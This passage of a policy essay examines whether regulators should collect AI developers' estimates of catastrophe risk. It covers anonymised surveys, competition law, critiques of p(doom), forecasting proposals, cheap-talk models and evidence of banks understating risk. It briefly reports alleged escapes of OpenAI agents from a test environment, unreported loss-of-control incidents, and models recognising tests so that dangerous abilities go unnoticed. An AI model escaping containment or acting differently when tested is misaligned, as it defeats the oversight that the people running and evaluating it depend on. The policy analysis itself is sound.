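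A newspaper could correctly report the same answers as odds of about one in 14, using the mean, or one in 50, using the median. The mean suits a reader who thinks each firm is equally likely to be right, while the median is the middle firm's estimate, however far the others are from it. The choice matters most when one firm disagrees sharply with the rest, as shown in this table, where only the fifth firm's answer changes.

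| Fifth firm's answer | Mean | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 3.2% | 2% | 2.6% |
| 25% | 7% | 2% | 3.5% |
| 90% | 20% | 2% | 4.5% |

A regulator that saw only the median estimate could not tell whether the most worried firm put the risk at 6% or at 90%. A high estimate would raise the mean, but a mean of 7% could also come from five firms that all said 7%. The regulator most needs to call the most worried firm, because that firm may have a more advanced model than its rivals or may have seen a test result that they haven't. It may also just be more pessimistic, and the regulator can't tell which explanation is right without knowing which firm it is, or at least hearing its reasons.

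All three averages would mislead if the firms had answered a different question. Suppose each had estimated the chance that its own models would cause the catastrophe, and that these risks were independent. The chance that at least one firm's models would do so is then

1 − (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.75) ≈ 32%.

This is higher than any single answer. Dates raise a similar problem. Unless all firms expect to reach a dangerous tier on the same date, the average of their expected dates is later than the earliest one.

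With so few firms, publishing more detail would soon give away their answers. From the lowest of the five answers (1%), the highest (25%), the median (2%) and the mean (7%), a reader can work out that the other two add up to 7%. Adding the geometric mean shows that those two are 2% and 5%. Repeating the survey can also reveal an answer. If a sixth firm joins, the others repeat their answers and the mean rises from 7% to 8%, the new firm must have said 13%, because 6 × 8 − 5 × 7 = 13.

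Readers might not find it hard to match anonymous answers to firms. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published by the European Commission, lists its signatories by name, and its safety chapter applies to only a few of them. If an anonymous list contained an estimate of 25%, many people would assume it came from Anthropic, whose chief executive has used that figure in public. If they were wrong, Anthropic would be blamed for another firm's estimate.

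A regulator could use a procedure like NASA's to learn why one firm's estimate was much higher than the rest. An intermediary could collect the answers, telephone the firm that said 25%, and pass its reasons to the regulator without its name. Those reasons would probably be more useful than the number. Without the firm's name, the regulator still could not inspect its models, and if the danger were urgent, the intermediary would need permission to break the anonymity, as NASA did for crimes and accidents.

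### Who checks the regulator

Under a confidential scheme the public has to trust the regulator's summary, and the FAA once gave a summary that was badly wrong. In 1981 American air traffic controllers went on strike, and the government dismissed three-quarters of them. The FAA then cited a falling number of near collisions as a sign that flying was as safe as before. Moore (1987) describes in *Aviation Safety* how a consumer group that doubted this used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the original field reports. In a sample of three of the FAA's nine regions, the group found many near collisions that officials had never entered in the database. The number had been rising. The FAA later raised its count for 1983 from 286 to 475 and for 1984 from 299 to 589.

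The same kind of law exposed a false reassurance in the United States and drove away reports in Denmark. A regulator collecting estimates of the chance of catastrophe would face both dangers. Firms will write their answers with outsiders in mind if outsiders can obtain them, but if the answers stay secret, nobody can catch a regulator that chooses the 2% median to avoid causing alarm.

Some of this conflict is avoidable. The regulator could commit to a method of combining the answers before seeing them, and an independent auditor could check the result against the originals, without revealing who said what. Having an intermediary collect the answers would also reduce the risk from leaks and records requests, because the regulator can't release names it has never held. The intermediary would still need legal protection comparable to the AI Act's confidentiality rules for officials, since a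 court could demand the names from it or a hacker could steal them.

These safeguards can show that the published figure is honest, but they don't give voters the information required under Häggström's argument from consent. A voter who learns that the median is 2% still can't tell which company is running a risk that it puts at 25%, and can't hold that company's leaders to their own estimate. Supporters of confidentiality have to argue that a truthful figure without names is worth more than named figures that companies have prepared for publication. Whether it is depends on how much companies would distort a public answer. The Danish aviation figures give reason to worry about distortion but don't measure it, because they show that people withheld reports, not whether the remaining reports were false.

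### Rivals comparing forecasts

Competition law creates a further difficulty, because the companies that would take part are rivals. FuelsEurope's *Competition Law Policy and Guidelines*, a trade association's summary of the European position for its members, warns companies not to exchange information, directly or indirectly, that reveals to competitors what they have decided to do or are considering, or that makes a market artificially transparent. A forecast of when a company will have a much more capable model is close to a product schedule. The Code encourages companies to share information about risk, but only in compliance with EU law, so signing it does not exempt them from competition law.

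Companies face a risk of litigation in the United States too. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The complaint concerns public statements, not a survey, but it would give any company's lawyers a reason to hesitate before joining one. A private exchange of forecasts followed by similar decisions could look worse than similar public statements.

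A company that sends its estimate to a regulator exchanges nothing with its competitors. The legal risk begins when the companies receive the combined result. It grows as the group shrinks, because each firm can use its own answer to work out more about its rivals' answers than an outsider can. In the five-firm example, the firm that said 25% can subtract its answer from the total and learn that the other four average 2.5%.

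This objection is stronger against the European plan than against collecting probabilities of catastrophe. A company learns little about what its rivals will sell next year from hearing that they put the risk at 2.5%, but it learns a great deal from hearing that they expect to reach the next tier within months. It might also hurry as a result. CADE reports that at the July meeting the AI Office discussed clauses under which a company may consider pressing ahead because a competitor has deployed a potentially unsafe system, and insisted that companies use them only in exceptional circumstances. A company could use a forecast that its rivals were about to pass it as an excuse to invoke such a clause. The AI Office could reduce both risks by keeping the timeline forecasts to itself and giving companies only old or very broad results, but they would then have less help making the estimates that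 the Code calls for.

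## The case against asking developers for a probability

Collecting developers' estimates, whether to publish them or to keep them confidential, makes sense only if the estimates are worth having. Some critics doubt that anyone, inside or outside a company, can give a meaningful probability of an AI catastrophe. Others think such probabilities can guide policy but want independent forecasters to supply them. These objections conflict, because independent forecasts are useful only if someone can give a meaningful probability.

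### Can anyone support a number?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known argument against using these numbers in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They consider three ways a forecaster could justify an estimate to a sceptic.

Forecasters can estimate the chance of an event by counting similar events in the past. An insurer, for example, predicts a driver's chance of an accident from other drivers' records, and choosing different records might change the answer by only about 20%. For human extinction caused by AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligence and whether people would lose control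 of it.

A forecaster can also deduce the risk from a tested theory. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. They can also use nuclear test data to estimate how much dust it would take to darken the sky and ruin harvests. The danger from AI depends on technical progress and on what governments do, and there is no comparable theory of either.

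That leaves personal judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of forecasting ordinary events, spent months trying to persuade each other. The median AI expert still put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less. A good record of forecasting elections or wars can't settle whom to believe, because extinction is so unlike those events.

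Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to work on it, and some people concerned with AI safety give a high p(doom) to show commitment to the cause. Both effects could inflate estimates from developers' staff.

Critics argue that unreliable estimates are a bigger problem in government than in private life, because a state that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and a percentage alone isn't a reason. Officials may also misunderstand the estimates. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom), or estimated chance of an AI catastrophe, was only 15%.

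Their conclusion is narrower than the title suggests. They accept that forecasts may help companies make their own decisions, and they don't ask forecasters to stop publishing. They want every forecast to come with the evidence and method behind it, and they want policymakers to ignore surveys that report only combined numbers. That would rule out publishing only the median of five companies' estimates. But they accept forecasts of milestones in AI progress, because these occur often enough to test the forecaster. The European plan to ask companies when they will reach their next risk tier would therefore be mostly acceptable, provided the companies defined their tiers clearly.

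### Deciding without a number

A government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide what to do about it. Suppose a safety rule costs C, a catastrophe would cause a loss of L, and the rule would reduce the probability p of that catastrophe by a fraction r. On a simple comparison of costs and benefits, the rule is worth adopting if

p × r × L > C, which means p > C / (r × L).

A hypothetical rule that costs $100 billion and halves the chance of a $10 trillion disaster is worth adopting if that chance is above 2%. Officials who reject the rule as too expensive are acting as if the chance were lower, even if they have never named a figure. The AI researcher Yann LeCun also relies on an implicit estimate. According to Axios, he calls any guess at p(doom) a wild one but says that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", which he could not say without some idea of the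 size of both risks.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer this well in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They argue that a policy's effects are uncertain in direction as well as size. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies might make superintelligence easier to contain, but it would also concentrate power and create single points of failure. In the formula, r might be negative, and then no value of p would justify the rule. They prefer measures that help whichever view of AI is right, so a government can adopt them without agreeing on p. Examples include incident reporting, whistleblower protection and early-warning systems. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they add better screening of synthetic biology orders, which would hinder an attacker with or without AI.

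Some decisions still depend on how large the risk is. A long pause in AI development would be a terrible waste if the danger were negligible, and might be essential if it were large. A reader of the 2024 essay commented that uncertainty "cuts both ways": if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary. They put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable political principle for deciding when the risk is unknown, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

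Narayanan and Kapoor called catastrophic loss of control a "speculative" risk, because research might yet show that the true risk is zero, and contrasted it with nuclear war. The AI Futures Project, a group that expects very rapid AI progress, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that nuclear forecasts are disputed too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and elsewhere two groups of skilled forecasters differed by a factor of ten on the yearly risk of dying in one. The project also objected to treating great uncertainty as certainty of safety, recalling that in early March 2020 some people dismissed the new coronavirus because a global pandemic still depended on unproven assumptions.

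Nuclear war is a better comparison than the pandemic, because forecasters in 2020 had earlier pandemics and case counts from Wuhan to go on, which is the kind of evidence that Narayanan and Kapoor ask for. But forecasters disagree much more about AI than about nuclear war. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates in the 2022 tournament ran from 0.25% to 12%, a 48-fold range, compared with a 2.5-fold range for nuclear war on Metaculus. The project concedes that AI is the harder case but says the difference is one of degree.

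### Asking how much the speaker knows

Lohn (2026), a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, agrees in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that a probability is a poor way to express ignorance, but would ask experts more questions rather than stop asking. Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Asked for the probability of rolling a star, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star. But you know of only one star on six sides, so the evidence supports a confidence of only 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 is due to ignorance.

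Lohn applies this to AI by dividing an expert's confidence into three parts that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). In these examples, the probability is C / (C + N). An expert who has weighed the evidence and has no doubts about it might say 25% because C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and I = 0. An expert who knows almost nothing either way could also say 25%, with C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996.

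Amodei's 25% could be either of these or anything in between. A regulator could find out which by asking how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. The answers would be as subjective as a single probability and no easier to check, but an honest developer would have to reveal when its estimate was a guess. Lohn's questions would therefore improve a disclosure rule, but they wouldn't meet Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for justification.

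### A forecasting system with a tripwire

The economist Jason Abaluck thinks that forecasts should decide when regulators step in, and that AI companies have too little incentive to reduce existential risk themselves. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes that a government agency or its contractor run a set of AI forecasting models, called evaluators, with read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each evaluator would independently forecast dangerous events, such as a biological disaster or the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors. Forecasts of a biological disaster, for example, would look 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead and assume that the company kept to its current plans.

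Abaluck wants each question to be as precise as a contract on a betting market, and gives this example:

| Part of the question | Abaluck's example |
|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI opens GPT-7 to general use by software developers before 1 June 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards |
| Harm | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least one million people |
| Deadline | 1 June 2029 |
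| Place | Anywhere in the world |
| Cause | The incident would not have happened without access to GPT-7, or that access contributed substantially |

The condition removes an ambiguity that another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay had noticed. People who give a p(doom) rarely make clear how much safety work they are assuming, and companies do some safety work anyway because customers want products that follow instructions.

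If the forecast probability of catastrophe crossed a threshold, the regulator would pause development of the most advanced models, and an extensive audit would follow. Work could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed lower for a fixed period. Companies that deliberately hid information would face fines, suspension or criminal charges.

Abaluck leaves the threshold open, except to say that a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would demand immediate action. He also suggests that the headline figure might be the largest of the separate risks, but that could badly mislead a regulator. With four independent risks of 4% each, the headline figure would be 4%, while the chance of at least one happening would be about 15% (1 − 0.96^4).

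The evaluators' forecasts would first have to be tested for accuracy. In June 2026 Abaluck found that the best AI models forecast about as well as the median member of the public but worse than superforecasters. He would use superforecasters' predictions alongside the models' until the models are as accurate. The tests would cover events that happen fairly often, such as model releases, benchmark scores and minor security failures. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies fully here, because an evaluator that predicts release dates well may be very bad at predicting a disaster that has never happened. Abaluck's plan to test evaluators on the steps that lead towards a disaster reduces this problem but can't eliminate it.

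### From test scores to estimated harm

SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, has tried to quantify harms that have a longer track record. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) examines one step in a cyberattack, in which a criminal group that has tricked its way into a large company's systems must create and install malicious software. Professional forecasters had estimated a 25% chance that the group would succeed at this step without AI.

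The researchers took five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. The fastest human team for each task had needed between seven minutes and five and a half hours. For each task, security specialists estimated the criminals' chance of success with an AI model that could solve that task but nothing harder. The estimates were 30–35% for the models of the time and rose to 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

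Only seven specialists finished, and the researchers excluded two for misreading the question. The specialists had split into two discussion groups. For the fourth task, three people in one group gave 55% to 60%, and two in the other gave 33%. The first group thought that such hard puzzles resembled real malicious software, while the second thought they revealed little about the messier work of an actual attack. More puzzles would not have settled the disagreement, because it was about what a solved puzzle implies.

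Later that year Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine complete attacks, from amateurs' phishing to espionage by powerful states. For each they calculated

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The nine worked through one attack, ransomware against smaller businesses, which required 50 estimates from each. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. The researchers had an AI model play five different experts to cover all nine attacks.

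In seven of the nine cases, the estimated damage was higher with the best AI of autumn 2025 than without AI. The size of the increase depended heavily on who was estimating. In the ransomware case, the human specialists expected a much larger rise than the simulated ones, in places by more than a factor of ten. Errors also compound because the formula multiplies four factors. If each factor is estimated at half its true value, the result is one-sixteenth of the true damage. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet, but argue that publishing them lets experts see exactly where they disagree.

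In a comment on SaferAI's LessWrong summary, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, Fabien made a more basic criticism. He pointed out that criminals will attack more often if attacks become profitable, and that victims will spend more on defence as their losses grow. Multiplying fixed factors misses both effects. He would rather ask experts who know a model in detail what damage they expect. SaferAI replied that specialists find narrow questions easier, and that a single total would not show which factors drive the risk. It also said its work on loss of control is more qualitative. Its percentages therefore don't cover the danger behind the most alarming public estimates.

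### What outsiders can't see

Independent panels can estimate how much harm a given ability would cause, but the developer is usually the first to know whether its model has that ability. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI acquired several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test.

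Suppose a regulator accepts both figures and wants to know the risk for next year. If the developer of the most advanced model gives an 80% chance that it will have those abilities, the risk is 0.8 × 1.5% + 0.2 × 0.3% = 1.26%. If the developer says 10%, the risk is 0.42%. The outsiders' estimate changes threefold depending on a number that only the developer is well placed to give. That number is a forecast of a milestone, the kind of forecast that Narayanan and Kapoor accept, so a regulator could ask for it without asking for a probability of catastrophe.

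Outsiders can run their own tests, but tests have become less reliable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could escape notice before release. A company's staff can also learn from a model's failures and near misses when they use it internally. Fabien doubted that benchmark scores revealed much about the potential impact of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Abaluck cites a more telling experiment, in which the model made a small AI training program about 52 times faster, compared with four times for a skilled person. Anthropic ran that experiment itself, and others know the result because the company reported it.

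Abaluck's evaluators would see such results as they happened. If they saw everything the company knows and interpreted it equally well, a regulator would learn nothing more about the risk from the company's own estimate. In practice, some of what a company knows is in its employees' heads, including their plans and suspicions. Abaluck himself suggests that companies could run internal prediction markets in which employees have to trade with money the company gives them.

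A developer's estimate would also be useful as a check. If the evaluators said 1% and the company said 10%, an official could ask what the company had seen that was missing from its files. If the company gave the lower figure, the official could ask which of the evaluators' reasons it rejected.

Häggström's argument from consent depends on what a company believes about the danger it is creating, which even a perfect outside forecast could not reveal. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism does not rule out using the company's own estimate for this purpose, because even an inaccurate guess shows how much risk the company thinks it is taking, as long as the guess is sincere.

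## Would developers misreport?

If a developer reports a high chance of catastrophe and one occurs, people suing the company can use the estimate to argue that it foresaw the danger. Officials can also cite the estimate as grounds for stricter rules before any harm occurs. These are strong reasons to report a low number, though publicity, recruitment and rivalry can be reasons to report a high one.

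### Reasons to report a low number

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It points out that OpenAI has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and quotes current and former employees who wrote of a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

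Those warnings were in words, not numbers. If OpenAI had told a regulator there was a 20% chance of such an escape, the state would have had a much easier time showing what the company knew.

The state also says OpenAI misled the public with reassurances about robust monitoring and secure test environments that did not work as described. It could have cited a low estimate of the chance of catastrophe as another misleading reassurance. Since both warnings and reassurances can be used against a company, its lawyers will probably advise it to say as little as possible, in the vaguest terms.

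These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes the picture they give. A spokesperson said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, which is little for a company of this size. But it also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices, as Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports.

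An estimate carries legal risk even if the company keeps it private. Fortune (2026) reported that Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT in June 2026, and that the state's attorney general said the company had ignored and suppressed internal safety warnings. Lawyers who read that complaint might tell staff not to write down a probability. This weakens the argument that a duty to give estimates would make companies analyse the danger more carefully, because a company that fears its analysis will be used against it in court may do only the minimum.

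Developers have a more direct reason to report a low number when regulation attaches consequences to it. In Abaluck's proposal, outside evaluators make the forecast that triggers a pause. If developers made it instead, a company just over the threshold could avoid a costly pause by lowering its estimate by a point or two. A company may also tell the public something it doesn't believe, as Exxon did when it cast doubt on global warming that its own scientists had forecast.

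### Reasons to report a high number

When Evan Hubinger of Anthropic posted that the chance of human extinction was above 10%, many people took it for what Axios calls "fear marketing", an attempt to make the company's technology seem powerful by saying it might kill everyone. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a price that could value it at $2 trillion. The other common reading was that the post was a disastrous public relations mistake. It can't easily have been both, and nobody has shown which effect it had on investors.

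A high estimate may also help a developer hire. Researchers who worry about catastrophe are scarce, and they may prefer an employer whose leaders share the worry.

A company might also exaggerate the danger to win rules that hurt its competitors. A large developer can spread the cost of lawyers and safety staff over more revenue than a small one can, so expensive rules may protect its position. California's law does little to help large companies in this way, because most of the burden falls on them. Developers that make less than $500 million a year face a less stringent reporting duty, according to the California Assembly. A licensing system that applied to every developer would help large companies more.

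Which motives most affect a developer's estimate probably depends on the setting. An interview attracts attention without triggering any legal duty, whereas a formal filing may trigger several and attract little attention. Amodei's 25%, given on a conference stage, is therefore a poor guide to what Anthropic would report if regulators used the answer to decide whether it could release its next model.

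### When nobody can check the number

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can check it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much an informed party can convey through cheap talk to someone with different interests. Their model applies to a developer reporting its estimate of the chance of catastrophe to a regulator.

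- The risk, r, lies between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely. Only the firm knows it.
- The firm sends the regulator a message.
- The regulator then chooses how strict to be, on the same scale. It wants strictness equal to r.
- The firm wants strictness equal to r − b, so b measures how much milder it would like the rules to be. Each side's loss is the square of the distance from what it wants.

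If the disagreement is small, say b = 0.05, and the regulator believed every report, a firm with a risk of 0.60 would report 0.55 and get exactly the rules it wanted. A regulator that understood this would add 0.05 to every report, and the firm would then report 0.50. Each side would keep adjusting to the other, so no exact number can be credible, but rough statements can be, because a firm that wants slightly milder rules may not want much milder ones.

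When b = 0.05, at most three messages can be credible. These are "low", for risks from 0 to 0.53, "medium", from 0.53 to 0.87, and "high", from 0.87 to 1. A regulator that hears "low" knows only that the risk is in that range, so it sets strictness at the midpoint, 0.27. For "medium" it chooses 0.70. A firm whose risk is exactly 0.53 would like strictness of 0.48, which is equally far from both choices. Any firm below that border prefers to say "low" and any firm just above it prefers to say "medium", so each tells the truth.

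The ranges become wider as the message becomes more reassuring. Each must be 4b wider than the one above it, which here means widths of about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53. Four messages would not fit, because even if the top range had no width at all, the others would need 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2, and the whole scale is only 1 long. In general, N messages fit only if

2bN(N − 1) < 1.

| Disagreement (b) | Most messages possible | Risks covered by the most reassuring message |
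|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0 to 0.26 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0 to 0.53 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0 to 0.70 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 to 1 |

In the last row every firm sends the same message, and the regulator learns nothing.

The exact borders depend on the assumption that every level of risk is equally likely, which nobody believes about catastrophe. The pattern still supports the common-sense view that a firm's admission of high risk, made against its own interest, deserves more weight than a reassurance, because the "high" message covers the narrowest range. But this holds only if the firm wants milder rules than the regulator does. If it wants stricter ones, the ranges are reversed and the "high" message becomes the vaguest, covering everything from 0.47 to 1. A regulator that doesn't know whether a developer fears regulation or hopes to use it against competitors can't tell which of the developer's statements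 to trust.

The EU's Code of Practice lets companies describe a risk as "moderate" rather than give a percentage. Under the conditions of this model, the regulator would learn nothing more by requiring one. Firms that used to write "low" would write 12%, whatever their real estimate was, and the regulator would learn to read 12% as "low". Requiring percentages would help only if something stopped firms from choosing them freely.

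### When silence is bad news

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with what it calls verifiable disclosure, in which a firm may withhold information but can't lie about it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom introduced models of this second kind in separate papers in 1981.

Suppose five firms have risks of 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 25%, and each can prove its figure. If all of them kept quiet, a regulator that knew the five figures but not which firm had which would treat each firm as average, at 8.6%. The three safest firms would look better if they proved their risks, so they would. The regulator would then know that the two silent firms averaged 17.5%, which would give the 10% firm a reason to prove its risk too. Everyone would then know that the last silent firm's risk was 25%, so all five risks would be known without a law requiring disclosure.

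This works only if the firm can prove its claim, disclosure costs little, and the regulator knows that the firm has something to disclose. Banks don't meet the cost condition, according to *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014), because a bank that reveals a high risk has to set aside more money.

A developer's estimate of the chance of catastrophe also cannot be verified, so it is much closer to cheap talk than to verifiable disclosure. No inspector can open a company's files and find the true probability that its models will kill a million people. If the company says 2% and nothing happens, the true figure might still have been 20%, and if a disaster does happen, 2% might still have been right.

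Outsiders can check some of the evidence behind a developer's estimate by repeating a test, counting a safeguard's failures or reading an incident log. But companies may withhold this evidence if nobody knows to ask for it. Xinhua reports that, according to California's complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Outsiders could not fault OpenAI for withholding the others while they didn't know those incidents existed. A regulator would therefore do better to ask for specified records along with the estimate, so that it can easily notice a missing record and the developer has to explain any conflict between the estimate and the records.

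### What banks reported

Banks have faced a similar temptation to understate risk for decades, and their estimates are much easier to check. A bank must raise part of its funding as capital, roughly its shareholders' own money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. The international Basel rules require more capital for riskier assets. They let large banks calculate some of those risks with their own models, so a bank that reports a lower risk can operate with less capital.

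*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) studies banks' reports of their trading risk. A bank reports a daily "value-at-risk", a loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. With about 63 trading days in a quarter, a bank that reports accurately should exceed the figure 0.63 times a quarter on average. A bank that takes bigger gambles should report a bigger figure, but shouldn't exceed it more often. Exceeding it too often is therefore a sign that the bank has understated its risk, by mistake or on purpose.

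Begley and colleagues collected 497 quarterly observations of 16 large American, Canadian and European commercial banks from 2002 to 2013. Overall the banks looked honest, with an average of 0.54 breaches a quarter, but the average rose from 0.09 in 2002 to 2006 to 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. A crash can cause breaches even when a bank estimates its risks honestly, so the researchers compared each bank with its own usual record and with other banks in the same quarter. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, a typical-sized change in these data, it had 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter, about twice the overall average. Banks understated their risks most when extra capital would have been most expensive to raise.

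Regulators had tried to discourage this. A bank with five or more breaches in a year faced closer scrutiny and a higher capital requirement, which rose with further breaches, up to ten. Begley and colleagues found that banks just over this line had almost five times as many breaches in the following quarter as banks just under it. Their explanation is that a bank with five breaches has already incurred much of the penalty that a bank with four can still avoid. Banks with five breaches may also have slightly worse models, but that seems unlikely to explain a fivefold difference.

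Loans allow a cleaner comparison because several banks may estimate the same company's chance of defaulting in the next year. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) used German records from the years after the new rules were introduced in 2007. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, 45 chose to use their own models. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank's estimates affected capital requirements for only some of its loans.

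For the same company in the same year, banks reported default probabilities 22% to 29% lower when the estimate affected how much capital they had to hold. At the median probability of 0.38%, this reduced the capital they needed by 12.5% to 17.5%. Even so, losses on these loans were similar or higher. Banks also charged interest rates on them that were at least as high, which suggests that they knew about risks missing from their reports. Behn and colleagues calculated that using actual default rates instead of the banks' estimates would have raised the required capital for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

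It is less clear that anybody lied. When an existing loan moved to the new system, the bank didn't significantly lower its estimate. The worst errors were in estimates for loans that banks made after the reform. Behn and colleagues say that their findings are not about outright fraud, and that the new rules changed banks' incentives in ways that made the models less accurate. A lender choosing among defensible assumptions can come to favour those that cost it less, without ever reporting a number it knows to be false. The bias appeared even though supervisors had approved every model after at least three years of use inside the bank.

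American data show a similar pattern. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' incentives and inconsistent risk models*, examined loans that several banks had made jointly. The 2014 version of the paper covers 14,870 loans and 15 banks between 2010 and 2013. The banks were judging the same borrower at the same time, so their estimates of the probability of default should have been similar. But one bank's estimates averaged 25% below the middle estimate for each loan, and another's averaged 69% above it.

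Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates. When a bank's main capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its estimated default probabilities were 0.07 points lower on average. For half of the loans, that was at least a tenth of the middle estimate, which was 0.7% or less. Across whole portfolios, the gap between banks with low and high capital reached about one percentage point. According to the 2014 paper, a gap that size could change a typical loan's risk-weighted value, on which its capital requirement depends, by 33%. Slides by Plosser and Santos on the same data give a maximum of 20%, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

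The bias was weaker for loans to publicly traded companies, which outsiders already know a lot about. Behn and colleagues also found smaller effects for the few German borrowers with an outside credit rating. A developer might likewise be more careful with its estimate if independent forecasters had published their own.

Firestone and Rezende (2013) found that nine large American banks' estimates of the probability of default varied a great deal, but that only a few banks were consistently above or below the median. More banks differed consistently in their estimates of how much they would lose if a borrower defaulted. Disagreement between estimates therefore doesn't prove bias, and the stronger evidence for it is that the errors grow when a bank has more to gain.

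If developers understated their estimates by the same proportion as the German banks, a sincere 10% would become a reported 7% or 8%. A regulator could tolerate that error, since AI experts' estimates differ from one another by far more. But the banks were estimating frequent events and knew that supervisors would soon see the results. A developer estimating the chance of a catastrophe has far more freedom to choose its assumptions, and there may never be an outcome to check the estimate against. The distortion could easily be many times larger if the number determined whether a model could be released. If regulators attached no consequences to the number, developers would have less reason to understate it, though they would still fear lawsuits.

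### A minimum that no estimate can lower

Bank regulators responded by limiting how much a bank could gain from using its own models. Under the Basel III reforms agreed in 2017, a bank calculates its risk-weighted assets twice, once with its own models and once with a standard method. The total it uses can't be less than 72.5% of the standard result. If the standard method gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €50 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. Behn and colleagues support limits of this kind, and suggest that simpler rules with less discretion might work better still.

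The limit caps what a bank can gain by understating its risk, because once the bank reaches the minimum, lowering its estimate further saves it nothing. It does not ensure that the estimate is true. The regulator also loses information, because banks with very different risks may end up with the same requirement.

An AI regulator could apply the same idea by setting basic duties that don't depend on a developer's estimate. For example, any model that passed a certain test of biological knowledge might need a fixed set of safeguards, even if its developer put the chance of disaster at one in a billion. The estimate could add to those duties but not remove any. The EU's Code already partly follows this approach, since companies must define their risk tiers by what a model can do. But each company chooses its own tiers, and AI catastrophe has no standard risk calculation like the one for bank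 loans. Regulators would have to use capability tests instead, which are less reliable because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

### California's ban on false statements

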